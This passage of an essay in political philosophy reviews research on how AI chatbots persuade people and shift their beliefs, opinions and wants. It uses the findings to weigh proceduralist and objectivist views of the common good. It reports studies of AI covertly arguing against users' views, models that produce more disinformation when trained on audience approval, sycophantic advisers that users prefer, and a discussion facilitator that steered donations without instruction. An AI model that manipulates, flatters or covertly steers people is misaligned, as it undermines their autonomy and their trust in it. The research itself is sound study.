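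*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested two models that wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts for an audience of twenty simulated people with different personalities. The models were trained on whichever message most of the audience preferred, so the training target was literally an aggregated preference. Training generally made the models more persuasive, but harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The other model's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

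*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly reports that training on feedback from biased users made models more dishonest, even though nobody had given them deliberately harmful examples.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained model and one from the same model before training. In 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This suggests that what worked on the simulated audience also worked, modestly, on people. It doesn't show whether anyone came to want the product more or only formed a better opinion of it from what they read.

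## How much AI systems have changed what people want

Most of the training experiments used simulated users, so they don't measure how much AI systems change real people. Other experiments did study people, but few measured what they wanted. Suppose an assistant talks to a villager about the road and the school. It may convince her that the school would cost less than she thought, which changes a belief. It may persuade her to vote for the school, which changes a policy opinion. Or it may make her keen to attend, which changes what she wants for herself. A collective target based on votes would reflect a change in her policy opinion even if her wants stayed the same. Most of the evidence concerns beliefs and policy opinions, with much less on tastes or on whom people turn to for company and advice.

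### Beliefs

A new belief can change what someone chooses without changing what they ultimately want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and would choose a different box if he learned which one held it.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments on people who believed in conspiracy theories. In one, participants gave their reasons and then had a three-round conversation with an AI model, read a single message tailored to those reasons, or chatted about an unrelated topic. Talking to an AI reduced belief by about the same amount whether or not the AI aimed to persuade, and whether or not it announced that aim, so people seem to have responded mainly to the information it gave them.

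How much an argument persuades people still depends on its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive, and people who saw the warning argued back more.

Defenders of corrected preferences can welcome such changes, provided that the information is true.

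### Policy opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

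| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, prepared for hours and could win £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

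The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims also changed people's views more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

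This makes the influence hard to classify. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and although a participant could check any one of them, hardly anyone could check them all in 15 minutes.

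When the researchers surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. This is closer to a test of preferences, because participants had to choose between the charity and themselves. But when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation.

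Candidates are harder to promote than policies, at least in the United States. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points on a 100-point scale towards Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in the other two countries, changed how they said they would vote. A month later, about a third of the effect remained in the United States and about half in Britain.

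Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* notes that the participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and that nobody measured actual votes. These limits matter less when comparing kinds of persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

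*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no sign of such large effects outside experiments. One likely reason is that researchers pay people to sit through an argument, whereas ordinary users can avoid one.

### Hidden and open argument

An experiment on everyday chatbot use supports this explanation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

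Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue its case only when a relevant topic came up, so someone who mostly asked about recipes may have heard little of it. The result therefore doesn't show that people resist hidden influence better than open argument. To test whether secrecy itself weakens an argument, researchers would have to expose both groups to the same amount of argument.

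Experiments on disclosure suggest that AI is more persuasive when it hides its aim to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. This uniformity is less striking than it sounds, because the statistical method pulls the estimates for single issues towards the average, and the researchers had picked issues on which AI had been persuasive before. *Just the Facts* found little difference when the AI announced its aim, so disclosure may matter less when people are correcting a factual belief than when they are judging a policy.

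Secrecy therefore probably makes an argument more persuasive but gives an AI system fewer chances to make it. The number of chances depends on the subject. Economic policy may seldom come up, but someone who talks to a chatbot about her marriage every evening raises that subject herself.

These studies use "covert" more loosely than Colburn does, since someone could learn of the chatbot's aim and still accept its arguments.

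### Tastes, writing assistants and feeds

In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book to receive, without knowing that a fifth of the titles were sponsored. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the work as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases. But a reader who picks a recommended thriller may have the same taste in thrillers as before and a new belief about which one is good. To detect a change in taste, researchers would need to see what readers chose months later without the chatbot.

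A writing assistant makes suggestions about whatever someone is already writing. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment tested opinions on only one subject and did not show how long the influence lasts.

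Studies of social media feeds have had mixed results. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users feeds in chronological order for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile partisan content people saw on X for ten days, which shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

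Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 that moving X users from a chronological feed to a ranked one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but moving others from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. A designer who treats the accounts people follow as evidence of their preferences would therefore count some of the feed's earlier influence as preference. This also limits what the Facebook experiment can show, because people who switched to a chronological feed could have kept habits they formed on the ranked one.

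### Wanting more and liking less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring wants. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

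The researchers distinguished liking (the pleasure people get from something) from wanting (the desire to seek or continue it). In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

The desire for AI company did not fade in the same way. When conversations ended, people who used relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder on average than people who used the colder versions, and this gap grew over the month. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI company in future. Yet their emotional health and social lives were no better.

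Wanting rose while liking fell for 23 percent of participants. That figure includes people who used cold versions, so the warm versions were not responsible for all of it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that about 4 more people in every 100 would show this pattern if they used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimated difference rises to about 9 in 100 between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

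Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad when a holiday ends without wanting a permanent one. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The finding about future plans is stronger evidence, although people don't always do what they intend.

If Daniel is like the 23 percent, each month he will enjoy the chatbot's stories less but be more reluctant to give them up. Counting his choices would show growing demand, but asking how much he enjoyed each story would show the decline. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when the warm versions have their greatest advantage.

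Other evidence on attachment is also mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which the type of conversation, and whether people used text or voice, affected how emotionally dependent they became. It also describes a survey in which people who were more attached to chatbots tended to have greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. The survey compared people at a single point in time, so it can't show whether attachment caused either.

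### The flattering adviser

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) examined whom people turn to for advice, using five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults and 12,766 conversations. In four studies, some participants talked to a sycophantic AI, which agreed with their views and supported them, and others to a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Some studies added a challenging AI that questioned people's reasoning.

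- In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when seeking advice. They wanted more understanding and more recognition of their strengths from people close to them than from an AI.
- In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral AI. The sycophantic one gave them more of both these kinds of support, but no more practical information.
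- In the third, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic AI, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough.
- The fourth was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group used none.
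- In the fifth, 500 other people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of AI, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6 percent.

In the three-week trial, people generally still preferred asking friends and family for advice over asking the AI. But that preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, in the group that used a sycophantic AI than in the group that used a neutral one. The sycophantic-AI group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70.

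These effects are small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied only about 56 times in 100. The group with the sycophantic AI didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers also chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary use might have a weaker effect. But many people use chatbots for much longer than three weeks.

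The choice in the fifth study is a hard case for anyone who wants to count choices. If a company could offer only one style and let users decide, the sycophantic AI would win with 273 of 500 votes. The people who chose it had just tried two alternatives, so they hadn't lowered their hopes for lack of better options. They also had an understandable reason, since they were especially likely to say that it understood them best. But they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

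But the participants chose between the chatbots after three exchanges with each, while the loss of satisfaction with other relationships appeared over weeks. The vote doesn't show how they would have weighed a pleasant adviser against slightly less satisfying friendships, so a company could not reasonably treat it as approval of both.

We could tell the 500 people what happened in the trial and ask them again. Many might still choose flattery and accept a loss of 0.19 points. A defender of corrected preferences would then have to count that choice, while an objectivist could still reject it if she thinks friends are good for us partly because they disagree with us. Nobody has followed the same people from the choice to its effects, so we don't know how many would later regret it.

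The satisfaction scores also can't show why people became less satisfied with their friends. Perhaps their friends were as good company as before, but people who had got used to easy agreement started to expect more of them, the reverse of the low expectations that Sen saw in the widows of Singur. Or perhaps some friends never listened, and people had good reason to notice it.

### Conversations outside experiments

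Experiments can show that an AI caused a change, but the conversations in them may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It used another language model to look for three risks: that users would come to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to express their own values.

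Severe risks of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common was the risk of false beliefs, at 0.076 percent. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, much more often than in conversations about technical work.

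Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and were not just at risk of doing so, appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. The researchers found no confirmed cases of the AI distorting someone's moral judgements. But they could see only what people wrote in the conversation, so they would miss people whose values changed without their noticing, or who regretted a decision a month later.

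People who had sent messages the AI drafted for them sometimes expressed regret, writing back that the words weren't really theirs, but most of those who had adopted conspiracy theories went on believing them. Asking both groups whether they approved of the AI's influence would therefore produce more complaints about awkward messages than about false beliefs that had damaged people's lives.

Users often sought this influence, asking the AI whether they were right and what they should do, and they seldom argued with the answers. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risks received a larger share of approving ratings than the rest. This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they let people choose a style. But the ratings don't show that users approved because of the risk. Some people may want to hand over difficult decisions, and others may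 have liked the chatbot's warmth.

### Small shifts and close decisions

Small effects matter less to a collective decision if they cancel out. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested argued against each person's existing view. If everyone used it, it would push supporters of a policy toward opposing it and opponents toward supporting it. Suppose 1,000 voters divide 520 to 480 and the chatbot changes the minds of 1 percent on each side. About five people would switch in each direction, and the result would stay almost the same.

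If a system pushed everyone toward the losing side, the effects would add up, and only people on the winning side could change their votes. The next table shows the largest majority, out of 1,000 voters, that such a system could overturn.

| Share of the winning side's supporters persuaded to switch | If half of voters use the system | If all voters use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 502 to 498 | 505 to 495 |
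| 3 percent | 507 to 493 | 515 to 485 |
| 21 percent | 558 to 442 | 632 to 368 |

The first and last rows use the effects that Velez and colleagues found for covert and open argument. The middle row assumes that an open conversation's effect fades by the same proportion as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which would leave about 3 of the 21 points. Combining experiments this way gives only rough estimates, and a rival system arguing the other side could cancel much of the effect. But the table shows why a company or government might care about a shift that hardly any user would notice. The 21 percent case is unlikely because nearly everyone would have to have a persuasive conversation shortly before voting.

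Tadepalli's observation that large effects haven't appeared in politics is good evidence against the last row, but weaker evidence against the first. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily miss a shift of half a point. If nearly everyone used the same few systems, researchers would also have trouble finding similar non-users for comparison.

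The arithmetic concerns votes, and none of these studies shows that AI has lastingly changed what a whole population wants from life. Preferences about AI may be the first to change on that scale. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used relationship-seeking AI became more interested in AI companionship. They also became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. If a country voted on how warm chatbots may be, or on whether AI systems should have rights, those systems might already have influenced many of the voters.

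## Whether a fair procedure needs a standard of the good, and who would set one

AI systems may influence many voters before those voters decide how to govern AI, and deprivation changed the village women's wants before they voted for the road. A fair count corrects neither problem. Proceduralists could also require that everyone has had some schooling, that nobody fears violence for speaking up, and that no company has secretly steered the discussion. But they would have to explain why those conditions matter, and an objectivist will suspect that the explanation is a theory of what is good for people.

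### What a fair procedure takes for granted

The proceduralist therefore faces a dilemma. If her procedure counts whatever preferences people bring to it, it passes on the effects of deprivation and manipulation, as in the village's vote for the road. If it first requires that people have education, security and freedom from manipulation, it seems to contain a short list of goods that nobody voted for.

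Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Amartya Sen faces this problem. Sen wanted citizens to work out through discussion which capabilities they have reason to value. He knew that people's views depend on their position, and compared this to the way the sun and moon look the same size from the earth. Discussion with others is meant to correct for this. Jansson objects that Sen values the discussion before any discussion has endorsed it, so he must also value in advance the capabilities people need to take part. The discussion also aims at personal autonomy, a controversial ideal because some people would rather follow tradition or religion in deciding what to value.

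The objection about capabilities relies on too quick an inference from what a procedure needs to what is good in life. A proceduralist can require literacy because someone who can't read the proposals has less say over them. Similarly, a court provides an interpreter for a defendant who doesn't speak the language, which doesn't imply that the judges have a view about the value of languages.

The objection about autonomy is harder to answer, because we can ask why people should have an equal say. The proceduralist has to reply that citizens are equals and owe each other a justification for the rules they impose. That is a moral commitment, so she shouldn't call her procedure neutral. But the commitment concerns how people may treat one another and leaves open most questions about which lives go best.

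### Conditions for equal citizens

John Rawls argued that citizens need certain "primary goods" whatever they want from life, including basic liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. A nun and a stockbroker can both accept this list even if they disagree about whether religious life is worthwhile.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) objects that the same means give different people different opportunities. A disabled person with the same income as everyone else can often do far less with it. The problem affects participation too, since a printed notice of a village meeting is no use to a blind villager.

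In a 1999 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a standard that uses capabilities but is still about citizenship. She held that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Under this standard, Vasanti, whose husband beat her, would have had a claim to somewhere safe to live and a way to earn money, whatever anyone thought about the best kind of marriage.

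The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that egalitarians disagree about how far people's aspirations should affect their fair share. Anderson thought the strength of a citizen's claim on others depends on which interest is at stake, not on how much she cares about it. Meena, the forty-year-old who would rather not go to evening classes, would get less in a bargain because she wants less, but under Anderson's standard her claim to an education is as strong as anyone's. She may decline the class and still have the claim if she changes her mind at sixty.

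Anderson's standard helps less with goods that have little to do with citizenship. Suppose Leela can read, votes, speaks at meetings and is safe at home. She has also worked every spare hour since she was eight, and thinks rest is for other people. Nussbaum's list includes being able to play and enjoy recreation, so on her view Leela lacks something her society owes her. If the men of the village rest while the women work, Anderson could object to the inequality. If everyone works as much as Leela does, Anderson's tests give no clear reason to object, as long as people still have time to take part in politics.

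A proceduralist can accept this. On that view, the villagers may decide to secure everyone a free afternoon, and Leela can take part in that decision, but justice doesn't require them to secure it. An objectivist will object that Leela's freedom to ask for rest is worth little if she has never thought of wanting it. The two sides would mostly recommend the same policies on schooling and safety, but they disagree more about people like Leela.

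### Who writes the list?

The objectivist also faces a dilemma over who decides the list of goods. If a few experts write it, they may have adapted to their own circumstances, including their privileges. A comfortable professor, for example, may never have noticed how much depends on having a road. If the experts let the public approve the list, people who have learned to do without something may remove it.

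Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, calls the two ways of choosing capabilities the philosophical and the democratic solution, and takes Nussbaum and Sen as their defenders. Nussbaum's list has ten entries, from life and bodily health to control over one's political and material environment. Sen has drawn up lists too, and he helped to design the Human Development Index, which compares countries on a very small number of capabilities. He objects to a single list that theorists fix for every purpose, for three main reasons:

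- Different tasks need different lists. An index that compares countries has to use the statistics that exist, whereas a constitution doesn't.
- Circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health. Access to the internet has since become important as well.
- Public discussion can reveal goods that people had overlooked. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to the freedom not to have a fixed role in the family.

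A list also needs weights. Sen points out that if we always ranked nourishment above shelter, the smallest gain in nourishment would matter more than a large loss of shelter. In the village, the road might take people to a clinic, and the school would teach girls to read. Health and education are both on Nussbaum's list, so the village can't use the list to decide which to build first. Nussbaum would say that a society that can't provide both is not yet fully just, and that it may have to set temporary priorities. That seems right, but someone still has to set those priorities.

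Sen also thinks capabilities cannot measure everything that matters. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men. If we cared only about giving everyone the same capability for a long life, we would have a reason to give men more medical attention than women with the same illness. Most people would find that unfair, so even an objectivist needs some standard for how institutions treat people, as well as one for how their lives turn out.

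Nussbaum's best reply is that Sen needs a list too. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she argues that promoting freedom in general makes little sense, because freedoms conflict. Rich people's freedom to pay for political campaigns makes poor people's votes worth less. Laws against marital rape limit a freedom that many men have wanted to keep. Anyone who favours these laws has judged that some freedoms matter more than others, and a published list at least lets people see that judgement and dispute it.

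She tries to avoid imposing the list by making its entries general, letting citizens work out the specifics, and treating the list as open to revision. She also hopes for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. The Amish, for instance, think it wrong to take part in politics but can still support everyone's right to vote.

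Adaptation weakens this hope. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, identifies three methods in Nussbaum's work: interpreting how people actually understand themselves, looking for necessary features of human beings, and seeking an overlapping consensus. Deprivation can lower what people expect for themselves, which affects the first method, and what everyone is willing to agree on, which affects the third. If Leela's whole village thinks rest is for other people, a consensus there will omit rest. Nussbaum could count only the agreement of people who have thought about the matter under good conditions, but she would then need to say which conditions are good.

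AI could affect the people who write the list as well as the public. Suppose officials in fifty countries ask the same few chatbots to draft their lists. The drafts may agree, but their agreement would be weak evidence of a consensus because the officials didn't reach their views separately. If developers trained those chatbots on what raters approve of, the drafts may also reflect the wants that the lists were supposed to correct.

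### Rousseau's two answers

Jean-Jacques Rousseau faced a similar problem in *The Social Contract* (1762). He thought people could live under common laws and still be free if the laws expressed the general will, which is the will of the whole community and of each citizen in it. In *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, Hatch (2024) describes two ways scholars have understood this idea.

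On the procedural reading, the general will is whatever citizens decide in a properly conducted vote. Rousseau wrote that the count of votes declares the general will, and that a person who is outvoted was mistaken about what it was. On the common good reading, the general will aims at what is good for all, regardless of how citizens vote. Rousseau wrote that it persists even when citizens vote for private advantage, which would be odd if it were only the result of voting.

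Scholars who prefer the procedural reading can add conditions to the procedure. Gopal Sreenivasan finds four in Rousseau: the question must be general, the law must apply equally to everyone, all citizens must take part, and they must think for themselves. Sreenivasan admits that these don't guarantee a vote for the common good. Rousseau also wanted no citizen to be rich enough to buy another or poor enough to have to sell himself. The more such conditions we add, the more the procedure depends on a view about what sort of society is good.

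Hatch thinks both readings leave out half of what a will is. A person's will is a capacity to decide what to do in light of what she thinks good, so it needs both an idea of the good and a way of deciding. The general will is the same capacity shared by all citizens, who exercise it together, as supreme court judges decide a case. No citizen can exercise it for the rest.

This explains why an expert with a perfect list couldn't replace the village vote, since her decision would not be the villagers' own. But it leaves open what to do if their shared idea of the good has narrowed. If everyone in the village has come to believe that girls don't need to read, they could meet all of Sreenivasan's conditions and vote accordingly.

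### Procedures that tend to be right

The philosopher David Estlund offered a middle view in a 2008 book on democratic authority. He asked why, if fairness were all that mattered, we shouldn't settle public questions by tossing a coin, which gives every side the same chance. Estlund argued that we prefer to discuss and vote because this tends to produce better decisions than chance.

He also denied that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. A council of experts might outperform the voters, but people could reasonably reject any claim about who the experts are. Democracy has authority, on his view, because it does better than chance and at least as well as any other method that everyone could reasonably accept. Its decisions can therefore bind people even when they are wrong, as a jury's mistaken verdict does after a proper trial.

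Adaptation threatens the claim about accuracy. Suppose the school is the right choice for the village. Once the women's wants have adapted, a vote will certainly choose the road, while a coin would choose the school half the time. Estlund could reply that we should judge democracy by its record over many decisions, and that a village that votes and argues will probably notice its mistakes sooner than one that tosses coins. This is plausible for mistakes that people complain about, but less so for wants that the whole village has lost.

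We also need some way to recognise a right answer before we can say that a procedure tends to be right. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) had groups choose a candidate in a task with one correct answer. With an AI facilitator, 56.5 percent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 percent on their own. The result is encouraging for tasks where someone knows the correct answer, but nobody does for the road and the school.

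Estlund avoided this problem by judging procedures on whether they prevent disasters that practically everyone recognises, such as famine and genocide. That standard covers much less than Nussbaum's, and few people would reject it. But a society could meet it and still leave half its girls unable to read.

### An AI moderator

An AI system can also run the discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher of uncoerced discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

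1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the statements.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the group the winners.
5. People rank these and criticise the top one, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

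The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). About 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minority views somewhat more weight.

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what made the statements popular, removing the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 had the largest effect. So this tool for deliberation depends heavily on aggregating predicted preferences. If Jayamma, the brick worker, wrote that women's lower pay was simply how things are, the system would search for a statement she could endorse, and it might find one that pleased everyone. The participants never talked to each other directly, so no other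 worker could have asked her why she thought so.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge several fairness problems. The model may predict less accurately for people who express themselves poorly or write in non-standard English. They suggest handling 1,000 residents by forming 100 tables of ten and then finding agreement between tables in two more rounds. This would let people check the statements at every stage, but it could lose views that are common but thinly spread. If 100 residents want a school and one sits at each table, every table might leave the school out of its statement. The extra weight that minorities receive after criticism would help if the lone supporter at each table speaks up.

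*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A proceduralist should take this second point seriously, because the engineers who make these choices are setting terms that she wanted citizens to set.

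*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) later studied AI in live discussion. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide real donations among charities, for five minutes at a time. In the larger of two studies, some discussions had no facilitator and others had an AI that either summarised the discussion or asked questions when it seemed to be going badly. The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, although agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. People preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone, but it didn't make the number of messages more equal between group members.

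The AI also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that asked questions, and 3.8 points less with the AI that summarised. The transcripts suggest that the AI made unusual proposals seem more official by repeating them. The researchers hadn't designed the study to test for these shifts and looked at nine charities, so the exact sizes need confirming. Nobody had told the AI to favour any charity, but it still steered participants, and they trusted the process more with it than without it.

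*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion with an AI facilitator, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If a country used an AI facilitator in a discussion of how to regulate AI, the people most worried about AI might not turn up.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take more time than most people have. A representative that repeated Meena's stated wishes would ask for very little. To ask for more than she does, a representative would need some idea of what is good for her, which its designers would have to supply.

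### Choosing a direction for change

Besides limits on inner conflict and later regret, Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which they call constructive alignment, would limit how much a system changes a person's preferences in total:

Σ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

Here θₜ is a person's preferences at time t, π is what the system does, and π₀ is a baseline for comparison. E is the expected result, d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, and B is the most influence the designers allow. A further limit would prevent sudden changes. Kanwal and Tran also want the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

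The formula limits how far preferences move but not in which direction. Suppose a pupil's interest in reading would be 5 out of 10 without any system. A tutor that raises it to 8 and a video app that lowers it to 2 have each moved it by 3, so they use up the same amount of B. If the baseline is instead a good human teacher who would have raised it to 8, the tutor scores 0 and the app scores 6. A system that had no effect would leave the pupil at 5 and score 3. Choosing a baseline therefore involves choosing a direction.

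Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that someone has to make further value judgements about which changes are improvements. They leave open who that should be, and every candidate has a weakness. The company earns more if people use its product more. A government could teach people to admire it. The user can judge well if, like Daniel, she remembers enjoying long novels, but less well if, like Meena, she has never had what she might want. A panel of citizens could decide, but an AI might moderate its discussion.

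Most adult users still seem best placed to choose the direction of their own lives, because they can change their minds and they bear the consequences. The public would then only need to prohibit deceit and decide what a system must tell everyone, such as that free classes exist. These rules would not revive a want Meena has lost, but they would stop a system from hiding what could revive it.

### Safeguards that either side could accept

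Objectivists and proceduralists can agree on some precautions without settling what the common good is.

| Safeguard | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording preferences before people use a system | Changes during use | Earlier deprivation, and whether a change is an improvement |
| Comparing users with people who lack the system | Changes that the system caused | Effects that spread to non-users, and faults that both groups share |
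| Separating those who ask about preferences from those who profit from them | Deliberate steering for gain | Steering that nobody intends |
| Protected minimums | Severe loss, even if nobody complains | Losses above the minimum, and errors in setting it |
| Rights to revise and exit | Mistakes that people notice | Changes that people have come to approve of, and decisions they can't undo |

Recording preferences early takes little effort, and later recollection is a poor substitute, as Köke and Perino found when they asked people to recall their earlier satisfaction scores. A record would show that Daniel once preferred novels, but a record of Meena's preferences from last year would show the same low expectations she has today. Recorded preferences also shouldn't override current ones, because a pupil who has come to love mathematics may reasonably reject what she wanted before.

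Comparison groups show whether the system caused a change. Parisi and colleagues needed discussions without AI to estimate how much it changed donations. Asking participants whether they trusted the process would have given the wrong impression. Organisers don't always include such a group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied three deliberative polls with an automated moderator, but one had no control group, so the researchers couldn't tell how opinions in that poll would have changed without deliberation.

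Detecting small effects also requires very large groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point in an evenly divided vote, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 39,000 people with the system and 39,000 without it. For a shift of 5 points, they would need about 1,600 in each group. Once nearly everyone uses an AI system, the people who don't will be unusual, so governments would have to arrange comparisons early or delay access for some people at random.

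The developer of Daniel's chatbot profited from the taste it measured, so having someone independent survey readers would have helped. A public statistics office could do this without a stake in how long people read. But independence removes only the profit motive, and the AI in the charity experiment had nothing to gain. An independent office that used that AI would have had the same problem.

Protected minimums most help people who ask for little, because no one has to complain to receive them. In Nussbaum's view, a society may not take away anyone's basic entitlements in order to increase overall well-being. She compares this with the Indian Supreme Court's doctrine that some features of the constitution are so essential that not even an amendment can remove them. The court set out the doctrine in 1973 and reaffirmed it in 1980, after Indira Gandhi's government had suspended civil liberties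 and used its majority to amend the constitution.

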